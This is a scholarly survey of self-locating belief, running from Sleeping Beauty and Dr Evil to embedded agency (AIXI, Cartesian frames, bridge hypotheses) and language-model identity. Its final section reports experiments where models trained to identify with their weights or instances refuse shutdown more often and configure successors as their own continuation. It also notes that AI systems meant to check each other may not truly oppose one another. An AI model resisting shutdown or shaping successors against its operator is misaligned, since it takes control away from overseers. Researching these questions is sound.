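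Lewis thought that "very little" would happen to decision theory if centred worlds replaced possible worlds. This is roughly right for a single choice in which the agent already has its probabilities, but problems arise when the agent has to change them. Under Bayes's rule, the new probability of a claim A after evidence E is P(A and E) / P(E). If the agent was certain of A, then "A and E" is as probable as E, so the new probability is 1 whatever E is. This does no harm when A is "the atomic number of lead is 82", which never stops being true. But at 11:30 the professor is certain that it is not yet noon, and Bayes's rule requires him to remain certain of this all afternoon, even while looking at a clock that shows three. Starting slightly short of certainty does not solve the problem, because if he begins with a probability of 0.99 and receives no evidence, the rule leaves it at 0.99 for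 the rest of the day. Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, which allows for uncertain evidence, fails in the same way.

This kind of doubt can arise from the passage of time alone, without an external event. Suppose the professor sits in a room with no clock or window and knows the exact time when he sits down. Some time later he should be unsure whether noon has come, although he has received no message, forgotten nothing and made no mistake. His doubt also differs from endogenous uncertainty, which comes from an agent's own reasoning or from other agents.

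Philosophers have repaired Bayes's rule in several ways. *Recentring* rules translate each belief to fit the agent's new position. Under a rule that Namjoong Kim proposed in 2009, for example, an agent's confidence on Wednesday that it is raining today becomes its confidence on Thursday that it rained yesterday. This is simple if the agent knows how much time has passed. The professor in the windowless room doesn't know, so he would have to spread his confidence over several possible translations.

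Joseph Halpern and Christopher Meacham proposed *decentring* rules, which apply the usual method to claims about the world as a whole, such as "it rains on Wednesday", and let the agent work out its position afterwards. Michael Titelbaum's *restriction* rule lets an agent carry forward only claims that it is certain have not switched between true and false in the meantime. The agent can carry forward "the meeting starts at noon" but not "it is not yet noon". Titelbaum also needs conditions for when the remaining claims contain all the relevant information. All these rules let the professor change his mind about the time, but they do not all give the same answer about Sleeping Beauty.

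### Sleeping Beauty

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, brought this puzzle to the attention of philosophers. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all of this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? (How she should bet is a separate question.)

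The simplest argument for 1/2 is that Beauty was 1/2 confident in heads on Sunday and has learned nothing since, because she always knew that she would wake. The simplest argument for 1/3 is that if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. In 1,000 runs, about 500 wakings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails.

Elga's main argument for 1/3 does not rely on repeated runs. Beauty may be in any of three situations: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2).

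- If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday or Tuesday, since the two wakings feel identical. So P(T1) = P(T2).
- The researchers could wait until after the Monday waking to toss the coin, and this should not affect her answer. If she then learned that it was Monday, she would be considering a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, and should be 1/2 confident of heads. So P(H1) = P(T1).
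- The three probabilities are therefore equal, and each is 1/3.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty gets no relevant new evidence by waking, so P(H1) stays at 1/2. He accepted that P(T1) = P(T2), which makes each of them 1/4. If she then learns that it is Monday, her confidence in heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

| Position | Heads, on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
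| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| "Double halfers" | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Lewis's position has the awkward result that Beauty, after learning that it is Monday, can be 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. Lewis accepted this, holding that the news is evidence about the toss because it rules out a waking that happens only if the coin lands tails.

Elga's position has an awkward result too. Beauty can predict on Sunday that her confidence in heads will fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although she will have learned nothing new about the world and will not yet have taken the drug. This breaks Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, by which someone who knows what they will rationally believe tomorrow should believe it today. Elga explained the change by Beauty's position in time, which is irrelevant to the coin on Sunday but relevant once she wakes. Her confidence in heads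 is then a weighted average of 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. Since the probability of Monday is 2/3, the average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

Double halfers avoid both results, but they have to explain how Beauty updates her beliefs. By the ordinary rule, her confidence in heads after learning that it is Monday is (1/2) / (1/2 + P(T1)). This equals 1/2 only if P(T1) is also 1/2, which leaves no probability for Tuesday. Nick Bostrom defended a "hybrid" view in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* and argued that it only appears to break the rule. Meacham's decentring rule gives 1/2 both when she wakes and when she learns that it is Monday, because neither event rules out any possible world.

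An example of Titelbaum's poses a problem for that rule. A helper leaves red paper by Beauty's bed on one of the two days and blue paper on the other, and rolls a die to decide the order. Beauty wakes and sees red. If only facts about the whole world count as evidence, she has learned that she sees red at some waking. This has a probability of 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails, so her confidence in heads becomes (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3. Blue paper would have the same effect. Adding the paper moves her answer from 1/2 to 1/3, although she knew she would see one colour or the other and neither colour indicates how the coin landed. Any two real wakings differ in some detail of this kind, so a decentring rule gives double halfers little support outside the idealised case.

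### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Elga and Lewis both assumed that Beauty should divide her confidence equally between Monday and Tuesday if the coin lands tails. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* defends a general principle behind this assumption. In the paper's example, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, "Dup", in a replica of the base, and that Dup is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. The Force will torture Dup unless Dup surrenders.

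Elga called two centred worlds "similar" if they belong to the same possible world and the two situations are indistinguishable from the inside. Under his principle of Indifference, similar centred worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. Dr Evil should therefore be 50% confident that he is Dup, and Elga concluded that he should surrender. His memories of growing up as a young villain do not help him, because he knows that Dup has the same memories. Without the restriction to a single possible world, people would have to give equal credence to their ordinary lives and to a quite different world in which they are brains in vats, which Elga rejected as absurd.

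Elga argued for Indifference with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al, and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Both men wake up. Each may be Al or the duplicate (D), and the coin may have landed heads (H) or tails (T), which makes four possibilities: HA, HD, TA and TD. Elga made three claims about what Al should believe:

1. P(H) = 0.1, because he knows the chance.
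2. P(H | HA or TA) = 0.1, because learning that he is Al would tell him nothing about the coin.
3. P(H | HA or TD) = 0.1.

Claims 2 and 3 imply that P(TA) = P(TD). Tails has a total probability of 0.9, so each is 0.45. By claim 2, P(HA) is a ninth of P(TA), or 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for HD. Al's probability of being Al is then 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, as Indifference requires.

The third claim needs the most defence. Elga supported it with a version in which only Al wakes if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. The man who wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga held that this man has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%.

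Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, objected that this step is circular. A calculation shows why. Let a be the probability, before anyone takes account of the coin, that the man is Al. Then

P(H | HA or TD) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

This equals 0.1 if a = 0.5, but 0.5 if a = 0.9. So the claim that the credence stays at 10% is true only if Al already divides his confidence equally, which is what Elga set out to prove.

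Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, raised a different objection, based on Knight and Keynes's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A coin with known chances is a case of risk, but Al has no basis for any exact probability of being Al. When he wakes and learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, his probability for heads may become vague too. Weatherson compared him to Jane, whose friend Mack rolls a die and bets on the horse with that number in a six-horse race. Jane knows nothing about the horses. At first, her probability that the die landed on 2 is 1/6. Then she hears that Mack has won, so the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and her probability for the die becomes as vague as her probability for the horse.

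Weatherson proposed that Dr Evil should have a range of credences, such as 0.2 to 0.8, for being Dr Evil, and the same range for being Dup. This treats the two possibilities alike without inventing a precise number. It also avoids a difficulty with infinitely many copies. Suppose Morgan has infinitely many duplicates, each with a different number, L, on its left leg. Each loses its memory every fifty years and has the number of past erasures, R, on its right leg. Morgan cannot see either number. If L is 57, then L ≥ R in only 58 of infinitely many equally likely cases, so the probability that L ≥ R is 0. The same reasoning gives 0 whatever L is. But if R is 68, then L is less than R in only 68 of infinitely many cases, so the probability that L ≥ R is 1, and it is 1 whatever R is. Morgan therefore cannot give L ≥ R a sensible probability before she learns either number. Weatherson conceded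 that this does not refute Indifference, since its defenders can give up the rule that if a probability would be the same whatever the answer to a question, it must already have that value.

Elga was also uneasy about a consequence of Indifference. Dr Evil could protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that share his experiences and will suffer if they surrender. The Force could respond with thousands more, and the fate of the Earth would depend on who built the most. (The simulation argument, about whether people live inside a computer, also relies on counting observers.) On Weatherson's view, building more brains would be less effective, because a wide enough range of credences need not shift as the number of copies grows.

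### Pure and superficial self-location

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, went further and argued that no rational principle fixes Dr Evil's credences. The argument depends on a distinction between *superficial* self-locating uncertainty, where the centred worlds in question belong to different possible worlds, and *pure* self-locating uncertainty, where they all belong to the same one.

Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has only superficial uncertainty. In each possible world that person wakes at exactly one time that morning, so the question is which world is actual. A physical process, the biology of sleep, determines the answer, and sensible credences reflect what is known about that process. The professor in the windowless room has the same sort of uncertainty, since his question amounts to asking when a certain man has a certain thought.

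Dr Evil's uncertainty is pure because, once the physical facts include Dr Evil and Dup, no further process places "him" in one body or the other. His credences therefore have no process to reflect. An outsider can't even state his question, because they could only ask whether Dr Evil is Dr Evil or whether Dup is, and those answers are trivial. Pure uncertainty is also easily mixed with ordinary uncertainty about the world. Suppose researchers make two copies of a woman and dye one copy's hair blue and the other's green. If one of the copies asks whether the copy on the far left has blue hair, she is asking an ordinary question about the world. Her uncertainty is pure only if she knows every such fact and still asks which copy she is.

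Adlam considered two ways reason might determine pure credences. One is practical, since an agent might need certain credences to achieve its goals. But Adlam argued that in pure cases the credences merely encode the goals. It suits Dr Evil and Dup to act as if each had an even chance of being the original if they want the best total result for the pair, or as if each were certain of being the original if they care only about what happens to the original, and neither policy rests on a factual mistake.

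The other way is through a principle of pure reason such as Indifference. Adlam answered with Bertrand's paradox, which shows that "equally likely" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies what is equally likely. For example, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are chosen uniformly at random, but 1/2 if its distance from the centre is. Investigating an ordinary physical process can show which description fits, but pure self-location involves no process to investigate. Adlam rejected analogies with ordinary cases for similar reasons, and warned that people's intuitions come almost entirely from superficial analogies.

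Weatherson still required Dr Evil to treat the two possibilities alike, but Adlam allowed any credences that obey the laws of probability, so Dr Evil may be certain that he is Dr Evil even though he knows that Dup could be just as certain and would be wrong. Many people will think this unreasonable, but the circularity in Elga's argument makes it hard to say which rule of reason he would be breaking. Adlam did not analyse Sleeping Beauty's case in detail, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, but favoured the double halfers in a footnote.

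### Observers in a branching universe

In *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?*, Gao (2026) questioned whether one alleged case of self-locating uncertainty can occur. On the Everett or many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe with its own copy of the observer. This makes it hard to say what the probability of a result means. Lev Vaidman and others answered that, after the branching but before looking at the result, each copy is unsure which branch it is in. Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll used this uncertainty to derive the Born rule, the standard quantum formula for probabilities.

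Gao argued that such an observer would have to meet two conflicting conditions. It must belong to a particular branch, which on Gao's account requires its physical state to record the result, and it must be uncertain of the result. It would therefore need a memory part that holds the record and a decision part that has no access to it. The memory part belongs to a branch but cannot be uncertain, because it has no beliefs. The decision part can be uncertain, but it is in the same state in every branch, so there is no fact about which branch it is in. Combining the two parts does not satisfy both conditions either. Gao held that they are a single agent only if they exchange information, in which case the decision part would learn the result and no longer be uncertain.

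The argument applies only to quantum branching. Gao accepted that people who have been physically duplicated can be uncertain who they are, because their physical states do not contain that information, so the argument does not affect Dr Evil's predicament. Even in the quantum case, it depends on a strict view of what places an observer in a branch. Someone carrying the result in a sealed envelope seems to be in one branch without knowing which. Under Gao's own definition, a suitable correlation with the result is enough to place an observer in a branch, and a defender of Vaidman could say that the envelope provides one. Gao would also have to explain why a delay in passing information between two parts of a brain stops them from belonging to one agent, since people often take a moment to recall things they have stored.

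## Not knowing what one is

Gao's argument depended on whether two parts of a brain belong to one agent. Dr Evil doesn't know which of two men he is, but he takes for granted that he is a man whose body ends at his skin, so he never has to ask this kind of question. But a computer program may be unsure whether it is a file, a machine running the file, or a pattern that many machines share, even if it knows where all the files and machines are.

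The standard theory avoids this doubt by assuming a dualistic agent, which interacts with the world only through fixed inputs and outputs, as Alexei does with his video game. A well-known mathematical model of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends an action a, and the environment sends back an observation o and a numerical reward r. Demski and Garrabrant write AIXI's choice at turn k as:

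aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program that might be running the environment, and U is a computer that can run any program. The last sum covers only the programs that would produce exactly these observations and rewards if AIXI took actions a₁ to aₘ. A program that conflicts with anything AIXI has already seen drops out.
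- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the final turn, m.
- The alternating sums and maxima look ahead through the remaining turns. AIXI averages over what the environment may send back, and assumes that it will choose the best action every time its turn comes.
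- "arg max" picks the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose that one turn remains and only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, or 0.8 and 0.2 once scaled to add up to 1. The left button earns 1 if the shorter program is correct, the right button earns 3 if the longer one is correct, and each earns nothing otherwise. AIXI presses the left button because its expected reward is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the right button.

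Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could run. But no computer could run AIXI itself, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

*Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI and a scaled-down version called AIXItl, if given bodies, will eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". Because of the maxima in its formula, AIXI assumes that it will still be there, choosing the best action, at every turn until m. It can learn that the camera picture goes dark when something heavy falls on a certain metal box, but it cannot consider the possibility that its choices come from inside that box.

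AIXI does have a way to represent death, however. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, started from the fact that AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. They interpreted the shortfall as the probability of death:

P(death) = 1 − Σ P(observation and reward | history, action)

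If AIXI assigns probability 0.6 to seeing a light screen and 0.3 to seeing a dark one, and no other observation is possible, the remaining 0.1 is its probability of dying this turn. An agent of this kind provably treats death exactly like a state that gives zero reward forever, so its behaviour depends on the reward range. If it knows its true environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1, it will avoid certain death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it will seek death, because no reward it can get by living is above zero. In ordinary decision theory, subtracting the same amount from every utility does not change an agent's choices.

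AIXI also becomes more confident that it will survive the longer it lives, however dangerous its environment is. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in a safe world and a world that has a 10% chance of killing it each turn. After surviving 20 turns, it assigns the safe world a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.9²⁰), or about 0.89, and its estimate of the chance of dying next turn has fallen from 5% to about 1%. The calculation is correct, but a living agent can only have observed its own survival. Martin and colleagues showed that AIXI may still expect death from actions it hasn't taken, so an AIXI that has never dropped the anvil could continue to believe that dropping it is deadly.

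The anvil argument is therefore too strong if it means that AIXI cannot foresee an end to its observations. The argument is more convincing about damage short of death. An anvil might only dent the computer, which would then still act but reason badly, but AIXI's plans always assume that its later choices will be the best. *The Problem with AIXI* discusses Hutter's suggestion that a human could watch AIXI and cut its reward as it starts to lift the anvil. This might change what AIXI does, but AIXI would remain confident that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories.

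A careful redefinition of AIXI may do better in practice. The redefined agent works out which actions it should have taken in the past and compares them with what it sees its body doing. If engineers harmlessly tamper with its computer, the two stop matching, and the agent can learn that interfering with the computer disrupts its actions. It still can't believe that it does its thinking there, but it has a reason to protect the computer from dangers such as a falling anvil.

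### Agents smaller than their world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, a robot who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no fixed inputs and outputs, since a magnet can alter her memory directly, bypassing her sensors. She is smaller than her world, can think about and rebuild herself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her.

Emmy's size limits what she can know about herself. A complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, and *Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) points out that this self-model would need to be as big as she is. She would have no room left to model the rest of the world, or for anything that used the model.

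Restricting Emmy to small worlds doesn't help. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) considers a predictor that examines only programs that take at most t steps per turn. Running all those programs takes the predictor more than t steps per turn. Any program that simulates a world containing the predictor must take at least as many, so the predictor never examines it and gives zero probability to its own existence.

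Emmy's list of hypotheses therefore leaves out the true world, so she loses the main guarantee behind Bayes's rule, which is that a Bayesian's predictions eventually become accurate if the truth has some positive probability at the start. Without this "grain of truth", the predictions may never become accurate. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and initially considers the two equally likely, but the coin is fair. Whenever heads leads by six, the agent is over 99% confident in the 70% coin, and whenever tails leads by six, it is equally confident in the 30% coin. After 100 tosses, there is a 62% chance that one side leads by at least six. More tosses do not fix the problem, because the lead keeps shifting between heads and tails.

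Emmy's thinking also has physical effects. In Soares's "Heating Up" game, an agent can take one prize from a box of ten or crack the box open and take them all. Cracking it requires a very long calculation, and a thermometer triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent gets too hot. An agent that immediately reaches for one prize gets it, but an agent that first tries the calculation and gives up may find the prizes destroyed. AIXI's formula cannot distinguish the two agents because both take the same action.

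### Where the agent ends

An embedded agent can be unsure which part of the world it is, which physical process produces its experiences, and which copies of its program count as it.

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames help describe doubt about the boundary between agent and environment. A frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of ways the environment might be, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair. The agent can *ensure* a result if at least one of its options leads to it whatever the environment is like.

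Suppose two robots running the same program stand at opposite ends of a table. Each can lift its end or leave it, so there are four possible worlds. The table rises only if both lift.

| Agent | Options | Environment | Can ensure that the table rises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left robot | lift, leave | right robot lifts or leaves | No |
| Both robots together | all four combinations | nothing left to vary | Yes |
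| The shared program | both lift, both leave | nothing left to vary | Yes |

All three frames describe the same room but differ in what the agent can do. Even the two in which the agent can raise the table differ, because the shared program cannot lift one end alone. Nothing in the list of worlds favours one frame over the others. Demski and Garrabrant raise this problem about the prisoner's dilemma between copies: Emmy may think that she controls both robots or only her own, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself. Frames can be used to work out what follows from each boundary, but not to choose between them.

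### Which process produces the experiences

Even if Emmy has settled on a boundary, a description of atoms does not by itself tell her what she will see. She also needs a *bridge hypothesis*, a claim that links her experiences to physical states. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* explains this with an imaginary program called Cai, which receives colours in sets of four:

- cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta
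- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow
- cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow

Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the colours show its neighbours to the south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses fit what it has seen. Under hypothesis A, black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta, but the grid obeys fairly complicated laws. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and in special cases white tiles turn black and black tiles turn white. Under hypothesis B, the only change is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

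The hypotheses differ on the third set, in which the northern colour is cyan. Under A the northern tile had turned black, and under B it was grey and Cai misperceived it. They also predict different future colours. A has the simpler bridge and B has the simpler physics, and Cai has no obvious way to weigh the two kinds of simplicity against each other. If complicated bridges carry no penalty, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms each have their own link to some complex experience. If only the simplest bridges are allowed, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

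Cai also needs a bridge between its thoughts and its own hardware. People had to discover by experiment that they think with their brains, and Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood. A designer could build in a fixed bridge, but if the designer is wrong about how the machine's perceptions arise, the machine could never correct the mistake.

Designers could penalize both parts by their length in bits, as AIXI does for programs. Suppose A needs 30 bits for its physics and 6 for its bridge, while B needs 22 and 11. The totals are 36 and 33, so B is 2³, or eight, times as probable. If each bit of the bridge counts double, the totals become 42 and 44, and A is four times as probable. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* warns that designers might get these relative penalties wrong, and Cai could not detect the error from the data.

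The same method can assign probabilities to places:

P(world, place) ∝ 2^(−bits to describe the world − bits to pick out the place)

If we didn't count the bits needed to specify a place in a theory's world, an absurd theory would score best. A very short program can print every possible sequence of colours one after another, so its output includes everything Cai has ever seen. Picking out one particular 100-bit record from all the others takes about 100 bits, and counting those bits removes the theory's advantage.

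A prior of this kind conflicts with Elga's principle of Indifference. Suppose that Dr Evil has duplicates in a thousand numbered rooms, and that it takes 3 bits to pick out room 1 and 10 bits to pick out room 683. Under the prior, each man should think he is 2⁷, or 128, times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 683, although the two rooms look the same from the inside. These odds also depend on the language of the descriptions, and a language with a short word for room 683 could reverse them. Using the prior therefore requires assuming that one language is the right one. It also requires assuming that the agent already knows which places contain an experience like its own.

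### Which programs count as the agent

An agent that looks for itself in a description of the world needs a test for whether something is running its program. Requiring identical code seems too strict, since two programs can sort every list correctly by different steps. But checking only that their answers match may be too loose, because in the Heating Up game the program that takes more steps could lose the prizes. A comment on *Solomonoff Cartesianism* lists finding processes equivalent to oneself among the unsolved problems of logic-based decision theories. Soares also found it hard to define what it means for a world to contain an algorithm.

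Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel proposed a definition as part of infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy discussed in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). It builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world. Kosoy had already linked that difficulty to embedded agency in an earlier interview with AXRP (2021). In outline, the proposal works as follows:

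1. The agent's beliefs are sets of probability functions, and it judges a policy by the lowest expected result in the set, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's cautious bettor does. This lets it learn part of the truth, such as "every second digit is 0", without a model of the other digits.
2. Each hypothesis covers the results of computations as well as physical facts, since an embedded agent may not know what its own program will output.
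3. A world counts as running a program if its physical facts would be different had the program's output been different. A calculator that shows 56 is computing 7 × 8 in this sense, but a stone beside it is not.
4. The agent values a world by which programs run in it and what they output, and not by what it observes from a particular place.

The last two steps replace a separate bridge hypothesis with a general rule about what the world computes. The agent doesn't have to start from a location, and several machines can all count as running it. But the theory restricts the agent's preferences by requiring that running one more program never makes a world worse. The agent therefore can't prefer that a program that only suffers be left unrun. Many people would reject that restriction on their own preferences.

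### Agents that appear in their own hypotheses

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical approach called space-time embedded intelligence. Designers choose an initial program of limited length and place it in the world, which then runs the program and may change any part of it. To choose the program, they score each possible history by how much they like it, average the scores for each program using their own beliefs about how the world behaves, and pick the program with the highest average. This removes the boundary between agent and world because the agent is only part of the world's data, so an anvil falling on the agent needs no special treatment.

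The theory achieves this by assuming the hardest part. Soares objected that the designers must already have the right probabilities for how the world will treat their program, so the theory does little to explain how an agent could learn them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, thought the theory seemed to capture every problem of embeddedness but assumed too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

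A smaller change, called "joint AIXI," has the agent predict its own actions with the same programs that predict its observations. Programs that predicted the agent's past actions well gain weight, so its actions become evidence about what sort of world it is in. This is a form of evidential decision theory.

The change can make joint AIXI fail in a very easy environment, such as one that repeats the agent's last action and gives a reward of 1 for a 1 and 0 for a 0. The probability that ordinary AIXI gives to the correct record always stays above some positive minimum, because its list of possible environments includes this one with a fixed starting weight. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some endless sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct record shrinks to zero. If joint AIXI rescales its predictions so that they always add up to 1, it does learn this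 environment and every other computable environment that involves no chance. The failure may never matter in practice, because the proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the same idea into a fuller theory. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, and predicts both the agent's observations and its actions. The agent updates on both by Bayes's rule and chooses by the evidential rule, so its response is best according to its linked beliefs about itself and everything else.

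Suppose that each of the two robots gains 3 if both lift the table, loses 4 if it lifts alone, and gets nothing if it doesn't lift. The left robot thinks there is a 50% chance that both will lift and a 50% chance that neither will. A dualistic agent treats the other robot as a separate part of the environment that lifts half the time, so it values lifting at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = −0.5 and leaves the table alone. The embedded agent reasons that if it lifts, the other robot will too, so it values lifting at 3.

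Because the evidential rule divides by the probability of the act, the agent must never become certain of its own next move. (An agent that can prove what it will do runs into further trouble.)

The agent also needs a reason to think that the other robot is like itself, and its preference for short descriptions provides one. Suppose that each robot's program takes 1,000 bits. Describing a universe with two unrelated programs takes about 2,000 bits, but describing one that uses the same program twice takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues proved that this kind of prior always creates some connection between the agent's policy and the rest of its universe. They regard this as a principled reason to cooperate with similar agents. Causal decision theorists will reject that reason, as they reject similar reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

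If the true universe is among its hypotheses, the agent's predictions become accurate. Meulemans and colleagues met this condition with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let such agents predict one another. They also proved that a group of these agents will end up close to a state in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody tries. For example, a robot convinced that its partner will always let go of the table has no reason to lift, so it never finds out that it is mistaken. No real machine could run the full theory, since it requires unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter name this requirement as the main weakness of an earlier agent based on the same oracles.

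### What a language model takes itself to be

Meulemans and colleagues think their theory may help explain AI systems built on language models, which use the same machinery to predict their own words and everyone else's. In such a model's output, "I" could refer to several things. One is the model's *weights*, a file of numbers adjusted by training. A company can load the file onto many machines, and each conversation is then a separate running *instance*, which is a second candidate. The third is the fairly steady *character* that training gives the model and that all the instances share.

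*The Pando Problem* compares the question of what counts as an individual AI to the same question about Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that cutting it down leaves the others standing, but in another sense the whole grove is one individual. The answer matters for plans that have AI systems check one another, because those plans assume that the systems are separate players. If the systems are parts of one individual, they may not really oppose one another.

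Writers on AI welfare also disagree about how many subjects there are. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* contrasts the view that each conversation is a separate subject with the view that one subject underlies them all. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) adds that two systems can have the same kind of self and still be two individuals. If so, a model can correctly identify its character without knowing how many of it there are.

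If Adlam is right about Dr Evil, a model that knew every fact about the files, machines and characters involved might have nothing further to discover about which of them it is. Whoever trains it would then partly decide the answer. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave does not specify what the model's "I" refers to, while Anthropic's describes Claude as a character that an underlying network produces but leaves the relationship between the two open.

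In *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, an essay written with the model Claude Opus 4, Kulveit (2025) argued that people are already unintentionally influencing what models take themselves to be. People talk to a model as if it were a person with a self to protect. The model is good at predicting what they expect, so it behaves that way, and the conversations become training data for later models. Kulveit feared that models would learn to dread replacement, and to suffer from it, though nothing about software requires this. He wanted people to be less certain of their assumptions and to look for concepts that fit AI systems better.

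A reader of *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* objected that a model trained on human writing has only human concepts to work with. The alternative that Opus 4 offered sounded to this reader like familiar Buddhist ideas. Another reader expected models with lasting memories to come to think of themselves as persistent individuals, because that is what they would be. Both objections seem right, but neither shows that the assumptions people bring have no effect.

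Some experiments have measured the effect of telling a model what it is. Steven Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Mahzarin Banaji studied models' preference for themselves in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). In some of their studies they gave models a false identity, and the more confidently a model accepted that it was Claude, the more it favoured Claude. They noted that models might instead have accepted the identity more readily because they already favoured it.

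Hao and Ho changed the identity by training. They made five versions of each of five openly available models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They trained each version on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs to use "I" for one particular thing: its weights, its running instance, its whole family of models, its goal or its preferences. The last is the closest to a character. The answers explained what would count as the same self and when that self would end. Hao and Ho used another model to check that the answers expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

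The researchers then described situations and asked the models to choose, usually 64 times per situation. In one set, a maintainer proposed ending one of the five things and keeping the others. In later sets, the maintainer proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to a substitute, or making an extra copy that nobody needed. The table gives averages over the five models.

| "I" means | Refusals to end it, change in percentage points | Says an identical copy is "me" | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute | Approves an extra copy of itself |
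|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Instance | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |
| Family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |

Of the 20 changes in how often the models refused to end something they had *not* learned to call "I", 14 were decreases, so the models did not simply become more likely to refuse. A model that identified with its weights usually objected to their deletion, but accepted being shut down if the same weights would keep running elsewhere. Models that identified with their instance rejected even an identical substitute, as their definition of "I" implies. The family versions' 39% is less of an exception than it looks, because when they answered no, they typically said that both copies were parts of one self.

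Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. Models without the added training made the successor follow the human operator in 96% of answers. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences trained it as their own continuation in 43% to 48% of answers. In 94% to 98% of answers in a further test, these versions gave the successor the thing they identified with. That result is weaker evidence about the training than it seems, because models without the training did the same in 98% of answers when asked about their preferences.

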